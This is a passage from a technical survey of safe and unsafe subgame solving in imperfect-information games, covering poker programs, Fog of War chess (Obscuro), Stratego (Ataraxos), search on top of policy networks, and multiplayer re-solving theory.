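Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, obtained better results two months later, in May 2026. Without help, GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 mbb/h to GTO Wizard AI. Li and colleagues then gave the models rules written by experienced poker players. Before each decision, ordinary code identifies features such as the type of hand and the betting so far, and passes the model only the rules that apply. The model chooses among the actions those rules allow. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/h and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 80 ± 29. Slumbot, the 2018 champion, lost 194 to the same opponent,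 more than either model did with the rules. No solver runs during play, though the rules draw on what the players who wrote them learned from studying solvers.

Short matches show very little. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) includes 100-hand matches between language models and Slumbot, in which a model with only 1.7 billion parameters won 2,785 mbb/h and GPT-5 won 120 mbb/h. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, the 95% interval for 100 hands is about ±4,700 mbb/h, so neither result can be distinguished from zero. Tournaments between language models, like the heads-up event in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), rank the models against one another but do not measure how far their play is from equilibrium.

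The results against GTO Wizard AI also leave out part of that distance. Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take, which loses money even against an opponent who doesn't adjust, and choosing reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, which loses money only against an opponent who does. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust, so results against it reflect only the first kind of mistake. The language models mixed their actions much less than an equilibrium strategy does, and Provost and colleagues expect that an opponent who looked for those patterns could win far more from the models.

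## What if there are too many possible positions to list?

The safe methods described so far begin by listing every situation that fits the public state. In heads-up hold'em this list is short because only the private cards are hidden. One player has 1,326 possible hands and the other has 1,225 from the remaining cards, so there are at most about 1.6 million pairs. Poker solvers can also organize the calculation so that the work grows with the number of hands per player, about a thousand, instead of the number of pairs. In Fog of War chess, where each player sees only part of the board, the list can exceed 10^18 positions.

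### Common knowledge

Zhang and Sandholm (2021) illustrate the problem with a small game in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*. Chance picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and gives each player a hint. Player 1 still can't tell an even number from the next one up, and Player 2 still can't tell an odd number from the next one up. If the number is 50, for example, Player 1 knows it is 50 or 51, and Player 2 knows it is 49 or 50. Both then secretly choose heads or tails, and the payoff for a match depends on the number.

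Suppose a program is Player 1 and is re-solving its play for 50 and 51. A safe solution must not raise the subgame's value to Player 2, who may be considering 49 and 50 or 51 and 52. But the value of the pair 49 and 50 also depends on the program's play at 49, where it would be considering 48 and 49. If the solver changes that play too, it has to check Player 2's value for 47 and 48, and so on until it has covered all hundred numbers.

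The hundred numbers are the game's common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set such that both players know the true situation is in it, both know that both know this, and so on without end. Zhang and Sandholm build it up by orders of knowledge:

| Order | Which situations it contains | If the number is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those the program considers possible | 50 and 51 |
| 2 | Those Player 2 might consider possible if the number were 50 or 51 | 49 to 52 |
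| 3 | Those the program might consider possible if the number were anything from 49 to 52 | 48 to 53 |
| No limit | The common-knowledge set | 1 to 100 |

### Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, follows the rules of ordinary chess with a few changes. After every move, each player sees only the squares to which their own pieces can legally move. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king.

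In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) estimate how large the sets can get from positions where all the pawns have advanced two squares and block each other, while both players shuffle their other pieces on the three ranks behind. Each player's pieces can be arranged in about 2 × 10^9 ways, and the opponent may have to consider all of them. The two players' arrangements are independent, so the common-knowledge set contains about 4 × 10^18 positions.

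Real games are rarely so closed, because both sides try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games between programs, a player had to consider 17,264 positions on average. That number is manageable, but the common-knowledge set is harder to determine. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions that could each arise after both sides have moved twice. In one, White has brought out both knights, and in the other, Black's queen has crossed the board. A chain of nine links connects these seemingly unrelated positions, so a safe solver that starts from one has to include the other.

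Listing the possible positions can itself be too hard. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas et al., 2023) shows that, for games in general, constructing even one sequence of moves that leads to the start of the subgame is intractable.

### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, stops the chain early. In its simplest form, order 1, it treats situations in three ways:

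1. It keeps every situation that the program still considers possible, with everything that can follow, and computes a new strategy there.
2. If the program can rule out a situation but the opponent may not be able to, the method freezes the program's strategy there to the blueprint. The opponent's payoffs in that situation then depend only on the opponent's own choices. The solver adds them to the opponent's payoffs in the rest of the subgame and deletes the situation.
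3. It discards everything else, because nothing further along the chain can affect the result once the program's strategy in step 2 is fixed.

In the game with hints, the program solves for 50 and 51, freezes its play at 49 and 52, and ignores the other 96 numbers. The frozen play still affects the solution, because an opponent who thinks the number could be 49 or 50 has to choose one action for both, and the solver takes into account what that action earns at 49.

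### How it can fail

The solver treats the program's play in the frozen situations as fixed, but if one of them had come up, the program would have re-solved it. Zhang and Sandholm prove that this mismatch can make a strategy far more exploitable. In their counterexample, chance picks a number from 1 to N and reveals it only to the program. Each player then chooses heads or tails, and the opponent wins if the choices match. The blueprint chooses heads with probability 1/2 + 2/N, whatever the number.

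With N = 100, the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, and an opponent who always chooses heads wins 52% of the games. Suppose the number is 37. The solver holds the program's play at the other 99 numbers at 52% heads. Always choosing tails at 37 would lower the overall rate of heads only to 51.48%, still above half, so the solver picks "always tails" for 37. It does the same for every other number, so the program always plays tails, and an opponent who always chooses tails wins every game. A solver that handled all hundred numbers together would have brought the overall rate to exactly 50%.

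Zhang and Sandholm found three conditions that limit the damage:

- **Saving the solutions for later.** The program finishes the current game with the old blueprint, writes the new solution into it, and uses it only in later games. In the example, the first three solves switch three numbers to "always tails". The fourth needs only a smaller correction, to 8% heads, and the overall rate is then exactly 50%. Exploitability never rises in this process, but the program has to store every solution, and it gets no benefit in the game for which it did the work.
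- **Solving only some of the time.** The program decides at random, before play, in which information sets it will re-solve, and never picks two that share an opponent information set. Their changes then cannot add up. In the counterexample every pair of numbers shares one, so the program may re-solve at most 1% of the time. In the game with hints, only neighbouring sets do, and it may re-solve half the time.
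- **Starting from an exact equilibrium.** Order-1 solving everywhere then produces what Zhang and Sandholm call an affine equilibrium, a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to one but may be negative. It does as well as an equilibrium strategy against any opponent who plays one. To exploit it, an opponent has to leave equilibrium and become exploitable too. The blueprint in the counterexample is close to equilibrium, so being close is not enough.

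The proofs of the last two results work only for order 1. At higher orders, the solver also computes strategies for information sets that the program has already ruled out, and the program may never play those strategies. Different proofs cover the full common-knowledge set, but Zhang and Sandholm leave the orders in between to future research.

In tests on small games, order-1 solving lowered exploitability in nine out of ten settings, even though Zhang and Sandholm had forced systematic mistakes into the blueprints. In Liar's dice, where payoffs range from −1 to 1, exploitability fell from 0.181 to 0.125. It rose only in the game with hints, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. In the nine settings where it fell, the common-knowledge sets contained fewer than 30 positions on average, so the results provide little evidence about games with enormous sets, which the method is meant for.

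The same paper introduced a Fog of War chess program built on order-1 solving. It lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the top player on the chess.com rating list. It often lost after gaining a large advantage and then playing too cautiously in the endgame.

### Limiting the opponent

A stricter condition removes the danger of accumulating changes. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, prove that a version called Safe-1-KLSS is safe. As Zhang and Sandholm describe it, the new strategy must do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent strategy, instead of only limiting what the opponent's best reply earns in each information set. Since re-solving in any one information set then loses nothing against any opponent strategy, re-solving in all of them loses nothing either.

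In the counterexample, choosing tails more often at 37 does better against an opponent who always chooses heads but worse against one who always chooses tails, so the condition allows no change and the program keeps its 52%. Zhang and Sandholm object that the condition ties the program closely to its blueprint, which is a serious drawback if the blueprint is bad.

Liu and colleagues shrink the subgame further with opponent-limited subgame solving, which restricts both how the opponent may have reached the subgame and what it may do there. They claim only "some safety in the limit" for this version. In medium-sized poker games, both methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving for the full common-knowledge set. Opponent-limited solving also significantly improved a program for two-player Mahjong, a game too large for the older methods.

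In some games even one player's information set is too large to list. In GuanDan, a four-player card game in which everyone starts with 27 cards, an information set can contain up to 10^30 situations. Ge, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient Subgame Refinement for Extensive-form Games*, solve for a random sample of these situations, chosen to be diverse. They bound the added exploitability by the product of the chance that the sample omits a situation, the chance that the program's own earlier play and the cards lead there, and the most the program's play there could get worse. The sampling method did about as well as knowledge-limited solving in much less time. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) instead trains a model to sort the information sets of each public state into a fixed number of groups, much as poker programs put hands into buckets.

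### Obscuro

Obscuro, the program in Zhang and Sandholm's 2026 paper, plays Fog of War chess without a blueprint for the whole game. Before each move it starts from the strategy and the search tree left over from its previous move, and works as follows:

1. **Track the positions.** Obscuro keeps a complete list of the positions consistent with everything it has seen, usually no more than a million.
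2. **Sample.** It cannot analyse them all, so it works with a few hundred. If its old tree contains fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it adds others at random. For these it assumes that the opponent knows the exact position.
3. **Build the subgame.** It removes every position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out. Unlike the 2021 program, it does not freeze its own strategy in the positions that only the opponent still considers possible, and optimizes that along with the rest. This is knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving, which Kubicek and colleagues also adopted in their August 2026 work.
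4. **Solve.** It runs predictive CFR+, a variant of CFR+ that chooses each new strategy partly by guessing the next round's regrets. The opponent's options at the start come from a gadget game. Obscuro uses Maxmargin while its strategy keeps the opponent within every limit. Otherwise it uses Resolving, which is less pessimistic when no strategy can meet all the limits.
5. **Grow the tree.** At the same time, it adds new positions in the manner of growing-tree CFR, the search used in Student of Games. One player tries out unusual moves while the other follows the current strategy, and the roles alternate. Positions that neither player would steer toward stay out of the tree.
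6. **Evaluate.** For each new position, Obscuro takes a value from Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess, which assumes that both players see the whole board.
7. **Choose a move.** It picks at random among at most three moves, and only if its strategy meets all the limits. Otherwise it plays the most probable move. A less probable move also has to have stayed in the strategy throughout the second half of the search.

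Leaving the strategy unfrozen matters for bluffing. A bluff works because the opponent cannot rule out a position in which the same move would be strong. The 2021 program dropped such positions from its tree once play passed the depth it had searched, so it could find only short bluffs. Obscuro can keep them and search them further. In one game, its bishop captured a piece on a defended square. Black could not see whether White's queen protected the bishop, so it could not recapture without risking its own queen.

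Some randomness is essential, because an opponent who can predict every move Obscuro makes effectively sees the whole board, while Obscuro does not. After 1. c4 d5, for example, White can occasionally move the queen to a4, attacking the black king along a diagonal that Black may not be watching. More often, White brings out a knight to attack the pawn on d5. Black has no move that meets both threats. Obscuro rarely plays this opening as Black, but when it does, it can lose its king on the third move.

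Step 6 has no theoretical backing, since a position with hidden information has no single value. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that this does little harm in Fog of War chess, where the value depends mostly on which pieces are left, and that a deep enough search makes up for much of the remaining error. No safety theorem covers Obscuro as a whole either, because it never has a full strategy to compare. They defend the method by arguing that re-solving should help most when the starting strategy is poor, and that a strategy left over from the previous move is poor deep in the tree.

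### The matches

Obscuro scored 85.1% against the 2021 program over 1,000 games, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It then ran on a six-core desktop computer and played people at three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Against players with chess.com ratings between 1450 and 2006, it won 97 games and lost 3. Zhang and Sandholm left out another 17 games because of disconnections, opponents who quit early or opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. If all 17 had counted as losses, Obscuro would still have won 83%.

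In August 2024 it played 20 games over two days against the site's top-ranked Fog of War blitz player, who was rated 2318. It won 16 and lost 4.

Obscuro played only 20 games, far fewer than Libratus's 120,000 hands, but its results were much less noisy relative to its average gain. Libratus's average gain per hand was about a hundredth of the typical spread in a hand's result. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, Obscuro's average gain per game was 0.6 and the spread was 0.8. Equal players would produce a result at least as lopsided as 16–4 in only about 1.2% of matches, so the match is good evidence that Obscuro was the stronger player.

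The match is much weaker evidence of how much stronger the program is. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning a game runs from about 56% to 94%, equivalent to a lead of 45 to 490 chess rating points. The claim that it is "superhuman" also rests on one opponent, who had a single night between the two days of play to look for weaknesses. Fog of War chess is normally played fast, so the time limit is less of an objection than in ordinary chess.

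### Which parts mattered

Zhang and Sandholm switched off Obscuro's new parts one at a time and played each reduced version against the full program, at five seconds a move.

| Change to the opponent | Full Obscuro's score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on randomizing | 70.2% | 1,000 |
| Frozen strategies, as in 2021 | 58.0% | 1,000 |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 53.3% | 10,000 |
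| Opponent's starting positions weighted equally in Resolving | 53.3% | 10,000 |
| Simple evaluation instead of Stockfish | 81.9% | 1,000 |

Limiting randomness helped more than any other change to the search. As in the test of Libratus with its least likely actions removed, neither program looked for patterns in the other's play, so the 70.2% does not include any losses that being more predictable could cause.

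The program still scored 72.6% against the 2021 version with all four changes to the search switched off, so most of the progress came from replacing the older search with growing-tree CFR.

The simple evaluation counted only the pieces on each side and the squares each player could see. A version of Obscuro that used it still beat the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, scoring 55.0% over 10,000 games. The search therefore made up for the much cruder evaluation, but full Obscuro scored 81.9% against this version, so a strong evaluation taken from ordinary chess still helps a great deal. Most games with hidden information have no similar game that could supply such an evaluation, and in many of them a complete list of the possible positions would not fit in memory. For those games, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the evaluation by self-play and sampling positions according to a model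 of how the opponent behaves.

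## How is it done when the strategy is a neural network?

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces at the start, in one of more than 10^33 ways, and a piece shows its type only when it fights. A table of probabilities for every information set would be far too large to store, so designers train a neural network instead. This policy network takes in what a player has seen and outputs a probability for each legal move.

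The program plays against itself, and training raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. With hidden information, the strategy can cycle, for example from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Newer algorithms therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, called the magnet. With this penalty, designers can use the latest version of the network, whereas CFR's guarantee covers the average strategy over all rounds, which is hard to store in a network.

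A policy network can be strong without search. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), played at the level of human experts. Its developers left out search because there were too many hidden arrangements of pieces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that beat the best human players of a real-time strategy game, also without search.

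Networks still make plain mistakes. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) gives an example from Battleships on a five-by-five board. Earlier shots had left two possible places for each player's last ship, so only five squares were worth shooting at. After three days of training, the network chose one of those five less than 45% of the time.

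### Searching only where the subgame is small

Their program, SePoT, corrects such mistakes with the Resolving gadget and CFR+. A second network, trained alongside the policy network, estimates what each player would earn under the current strategy and several altered versions of it. The program uses these estimates as the gadget's fixed payoffs and as the values where the lookahead stops. It finds its own range by running the policy network on every earlier decision for each possible private hand, so it can start searching at any point, even if it has not searched before in that game.

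SePoT still has to list every history that fits the public state, so it searched only subgames with at most 100,000 histories. Few subgames in 13-card Goofspiel are that small, and SePoT won only about 52% of its Goofspiel games against a network without search. On a seven-by-seven Battleships board, its average gain was twelve times as large as in Goofspiel.

LAMIR, the program in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, needs neither the list nor the rules during play. In training, a network learns to predict what follows from each pair of moves, and LAMIR replaces the information sets of each public state with a fixed number of groups. It then runs CFR+ on this small learned game. In Goofspiel with 10 to 15 cards, LAMIR won 54% to 80% of its games against a network without search. It is not designed for games with chance events such as dealt cards, and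 its computation grows with the square of the number of groups.

### Search as one more training step

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, drop the subgame altogether. Their search works out what the program would play at the current decision if it had trained for one more step. They call a search method and a learning algorithm update equivalent if, for every blueprint and every decision, the search gives the same probabilities as the algorithm's next iteration. The basic method takes four steps:

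1. The program samples complete situations that fit what it knows, including the opponent's hidden information. Each is as likely as it would be if both players had followed the blueprint.
2. For each legal move, it makes that move in the sampled situations and plays on with the blueprint.
3. It averages the results to get a value for each move.
4. It puts these values into the learning algorithm's update rule and picks a move from the new probabilities.

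All the computing time goes to the one decision the program faces. For two opposed players, the update rule is magnetic mirror descent:

$$\pi'(a)\;\propto\;\left[\pi(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\eta\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\eta\alpha}} .$$

Here π(a) is the blueprint's probability for move a, q(a) is the value from step 3, ρ is the magnet, η is the step size and α is the strength of the pull toward the magnet. Moves with higher values become more likely, but the new strategy stays near the old one if η is small.

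A program that searches at every decision plays, in effect, the strategy that one more training step would have produced everywhere. Search therefore makes the strategy worse only if that training step would. Sokota and colleagues prove that a small enough step never lowers the expected score in a fully cooperative game, as long as the blueprint gives every move some probability. They have no such theorem for games between two opponents, but magnetic mirror descent and three variants converged in their tests on small games such as Leduc hold'em.

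The step size matters because the changes at different decisions add up. In the counterexample to knowledge-limited solving, the opponent wins by matching the program's choice of heads or tails, and the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time at each of 100 numbers. Suppose the blueprint's opponent always chooses heads, so that tails earns the program 1 and heads earns it −1. Without a magnet, a step of η = 0.02 makes the program choose heads 51% of the time at every number, which is an improvement. A step of η = 1 lowers this to 13%, and an opponent who switches to tails then wins 87% of the games.

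In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the gain over the blueprint also rose with the step size and then fell. With a good step size and about two seconds per move, search raised the average score from 24.24 to 24.62 out of 25. The best earlier method matched that score but took 180 seconds per move.

Sokota and colleagues also tried the method on versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players do not see each other's moves. With a blueprint that moved at random and only ten sampled situations, search lowered exploitability from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe, on a scale from 0 to 100. A network trained for ten million steps reached 20 and 15 without search. These figures come from training an opponent to beat each strategy, so the true exploitability may be higher.

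### Ataraxos

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) presents the method's best-known use, a Stratego program called Ataraxos. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. They trained together for a week on 16 graphics processors, playing 163 million games against themselves.

The team started with a strong pull toward the magnet and large updates, and reduced both as play improved. The magnet for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Weakening the pull too fast brought quick early gains, but play then lost variety, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. The team also tried searching during training, as ReBeL does, but this slowed the games too much to be worthwhile.

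A third network then trained for four days on games between the finished networks. It predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one square at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. If it has placed the Flag on one square, it can't place the Flag on another. The training cost less than $8,000 in total at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, which took about 5.5 billion games, would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

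Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. It samples arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. It tries every legal move against every sampled arrangement and plays on to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each move.
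4. It applies one step of magnetic mirror descent and samples its move from the result.

Suppose the network plays move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the magnet gives them equal probability. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With Ataraxos's settings, B's probability rises to 31% if the search estimates B's value to be 0.01 higher than A's, and to 73% if the difference is 0.05.

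Step 1 assumes that the opponent has played like Ataraxos's own networks. Unsafe subgame solving makes the same kind of assumption and can fail badly if the opponent plays differently. Ataraxos relies on its small step to limit the damage, and the team's tests show that keeping the step small matters.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 0.004 | 2095 |
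| Search as used in the matches | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Looking 10 moves ahead instead of 40, with 200 playouts | 0.26 | 2169 |
| No pull toward the magnet | 1.26 | 2174 |
| Beliefs based on random play instead of the belief network | 1.07 | 2148 |
| No penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1.26 | 1733 |

Search added 123 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the network alone, though the team warns that Elo ratings fit Stratego imperfectly. Without the penalty for deviating from the network's strategy, search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share, and it made Ataraxos far weaker than the network alone.

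### Ataraxos against people

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would have had a probability of about 0.00026 of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

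DeepNash has a weaker record. It won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues say its opponents were far below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with fewer pieces, gives a better measure of how much search contributed than the 20-game match, in which Ataraxos searched in every game. Without search, the network beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it won by 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Counting draws as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%. A difference that size could easily be luck over two 50-game series, although Niemeijer had learned about the program's style by the second series, which should have helped him.

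### A gadget game without a tree

Because Ataraxos imitates a single update, extra computing time can improve its estimates but cannot take it beyond that update. Kubicek and colleagues, in their work on test-time reasoning, keep training during play instead. They also reproduce the Resolving gadget, without building the subgame's tree:

1. The program copies the blueprint network and adds a small temporary network, which will choose for the opponent between terminating and following.
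2. A belief model samples a situation at the start of the subgame.
3. The program plays from there to the end of the game with the copied network.
4. The result gives an estimate of what the opponent earns by following. The value of terminating is the blueprint's own estimate for that situation.
5. The temporary network learns from these two values. The copied network learns from the game, but its update is scaled by the probability that the opponent follows.
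6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until its time runs out.

The scaling in step 5 reproduces the gadget's effect. If the opponent would nearly always terminate with a certain hand, games with that hand hardly change the program's strategy. Resolving adds only a choice between two actions. Maxmargin would be much harder to imitate, because with Maxmargin the opponent chooses among all its possible hands at once, and the program does not know in advance how many there are.

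The belief model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Given what the player knows, it generates a sequence of moves and chance events, one at a time, that leads to a possible situation. The program therefore never has to list the possible situations, and programmers don't have to write special code for each game.

Resolving also requires samples whose frequencies don't depend on the opponent's choices, but in ordinary self-play games they do. Training corrects for this by weighting each example by one over the probability that the opponent would have played that way. Under the poor Coin Toss blueprint, for example, Player 1 plays 3/4 of heads coins and 1/2 of tails coins, so the weights are 4/3 and 2, which make heads and tails equally common in the samples, as the gadget requires. The belief model keeps training during play because its samples would otherwise come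 from an outdated strategy.

### Bounds from staying close to the blueprint

A program can also use plain unsafe solving and limit the harm by keeping the blueprint as a fixed magnet. Let ε be the blueprint's exploitability, added up over both players, and let η now be the strength of the penalty. The two players together can gain at most ε by leaving the blueprint, so they cannot afford to move far from it. Kubicek and colleagues prove that the distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over both players, is at most ε/η. This holds however long the training runs, while the single step of the update-equivalence method is limited only by its size. From the distance they derive a limit on the new strategy's exploitability:

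$$\mathrm{exp}(\pi^{\eta})\le \varepsilon+\lVert R\rVert_\infty\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}} ,$$

where ‖R‖∞ is the largest payoff. With a largest payoff of 1, the penalty of η = 0.2 used in the experiments and a blueprint exploitable for 0.02, the limit is about 0.65, which rules out little. Making the blueprint a hundred times less exploitable lowers the limit only about tenfold, to 0.06.

The second bound also assumes that the program solves the whole game this way. If it solves separate subgames with beliefs taken from the blueprint, the bound applies inside each subgame, but the exploitability of the full strategy can exceed it. Both proofs cover strategies written as complete plans for the game, whereas a network outputs separate probabilities at each decision.

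In rock-paper-scissors and a coin-matching game, with blueprints close to equilibrium, the fixed magnet kept unsafe solving near the blueprint. When the magnet moved with the strategy, as in normal training, the program drifted toward an exploitable best reply. The gadget version started with a random temporary network, so its exploitability rose at first, then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

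### Tests of training during play

The next tests covered Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a two-by-two board. For each game, the researchers took blueprints from near the start, the middle and the end of training, and gave each method up to ten seconds per decision. All the methods improved the weakest blueprints, and Resolving improved them most. Resolving made the strongest blueprints slightly worse in Goofspiel and Leduc, and more time did not fix this. One likely reason is that errors from unfinished solutions build up from one subgame to the next.

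The larger tests used Battleship on 7×7 and 10×10 boards and ten-card Goofspiel. Each program played against a blueprint from a different training run, which used the same extra time for further training from the start of the game. Search won more than 80% of the Battleship games. Unsafe solving often did better than Resolving, possibly because the scaling in step 5 slows down learning. Both methods beat the single-update method, which barely improved on the blueprint in Battleship.

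These opponents did not search for weaknesses in the new strategy, so the results are only weak evidence of how exploitable it is. The method was also not tested in Stratego, where a single update was enough to strengthen Ataraxos.

Unlike a table, a network uses the same parameters for all decisions, so training it during play to improve one subgame can worsen its play in others. The program therefore discards what it has learned and restores the blueprint after every game. Ataraxos avoids this problem because its search changes only the probabilities for the current move, not the network.

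## Where else has it been used, and what is lost beyond two opposed players?

The safety theorems described so far assume two players with opposite interests. Researchers have also used subgame solving in games with more players, partners, or partly shared goals. How much of the theory still applies depends largely on whether the players can agree on a strategy, or commit to one, in advance.

### What goes wrong with a third player

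Suppose three players secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays each of the others a dollar. In one equilibrium everyone always chooses heads, in another everyone always chooses tails, and in a third everyone chooses at random with equal probability.

If one player settles on "always heads" and the other two on "always tails", the first loses $2 every round, although all three play equilibrium strategies. A player who chooses at random still loses an average of $1 a round to two players who always choose tails, even if those two aren't colluding.

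Neither problem can arise with two opposed players. Any two equilibrium strategies then form an equilibrium together, and an opponent who deviates can hurt an equilibrium player only by gaining from it, which equilibrium rules out. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem of separate choices with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but it can be achieved in infinitely many ways, so players who each choose one separately may not end up evenly spaced.

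Finding an equilibrium is also harder, because nobody knows a fast algorithm for it in general games with three or more players. CFR still drives each player's average regret toward zero, but the resulting strategies need not form an equilibrium.

Re-solving adds a further difficulty, because value can move between opponents. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example with a program and two opponents, here called J and K. If the program passes, everyone gets 0. If it plays, it gives K 1 point and wins 1 point from J, unless J chooses at the same moment to step aside. Under the blueprint, the program passes and J never steps aside.

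Playing then looks as good as passing, because the point J loses offsets the point K wins. But once the program plays, J gains by stepping aside, and the program loses a point. This loss can't be detected from J's value, because J's best reply is worth 0 before and after the change. Only K's value rises, and K has no decision to make.

### Pluribus

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. They aimed for a program that consistently beats strong professionals rather than for an equilibrium.

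Six copies of Pluribus played each other to produce its blueprint, which took eight days on one server. Pluribus follows the blueprint mainly in the first betting round, where it keeps all hands distinct. From the flop on, it always searches. When searching, it treats every hand in the current round separately and sorts the hands of each later round into 500 buckets.

In the early rounds, Pluribus stops its search before the end of the hand. It estimates the value of each stopping point by letting every player still in the hand choose a continuation strategy, which is a way to play the rest of the hand. The choices are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. In Modicum, the earlier two-player program, only the opponent had this choice. That gave the opponent too much power and made Modicum play too cautiously,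 so Pluribus gets the choice too.

Pluribus uses unsafe solving, with ranges taken from the blueprint or from its own last search. Brown and Sandholm chose this because safe methods usually did worse in matches. It is also about four times as fast, since most players fold most hands at their first turn and the program can ignore hands that have zero probability. They added two precautions:

- Pluribus always solves from the start of the current betting round, even when several players have already acted. The solution can therefore include opponents who played differently earlier in the round.
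- It keeps its own past actions in the round fixed, but only for the hand it actually holds. Suppose two actions, A and B, lead to identical situations. Pluribus may have chosen A, and a second search may return a strategy that always chooses B. Its plan for what follows A could then be nonsense, because the solver assumed that A never happens.

Brown and Sandholm argue that unsafe solving usually gives low exploitability when it starts just after new public cards are dealt, as it does here. But in their 2017 tests, the one case in which unsafe solving did far worse than the blueprint also started just after new cards.

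### The six-player matches

In one experiment, 13 professionals took turns playing in groups of five against one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. They played under aliases and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played against five copies of Pluribus. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers replayed each hand with another copy in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's.

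| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average win (mbb/h) | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional | 10,000 | 33 | 15 | 0.014 |
| – against Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| – against Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

The evidence is weaker than for Libratus. A one-sided test checks only whether the program wins. The usual two-sided 95% interval for the first match runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h, so the result is only just distinguishable from breaking even. Both experiments gave results in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

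The first match measured how much Pluribus won from the table as a whole, so it does not show that Pluribus was better than each opponent. The professional who played the most hands finished 142 mbb/h ahead, with a standard error of 86, and the human results are too noisy to determine who was best.

The organizers asked the players not to collude, and the copies of Pluribus could not recognize one another. Neither match therefore tested a program against colluding opponents, against whom even an equilibrium strategy offers no protection. Brown and Sandholm say that their algorithms "are not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium" in games with more than two players, but they present the result as evidence that self-play and search can still produce very strong play. In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Sandholm called the performance superhuman.

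### A safety check for more players

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved the first safety theorem for re-solving with three or more independent players. They measure a set of strategies by its best-response gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone. If the program replaces the blueprint σ⁰ with σ¹ in a subgame, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\sigma^1)\le \mathrm{Gap}(\sigma^0)+A+\Theta+\sum_q M_q+\varepsilon .$$

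- A is what the program could already have gained in the subgame while the others kept to the blueprint. A better strategy for the program can turn an opponent's earlier choice into a bigger mistake, which widens the gap even if the program is no worse off.
- Θ measures how much the players' total winnings can change. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee.
- M_q is what opponent q can gain in the subgame over the blueprint's value by replying perfectly. In the example with J and K, this term is 1 for K and accounts for the whole increase.
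- ε is how far the new strategy falls short of the best reply to the blueprint opponents.

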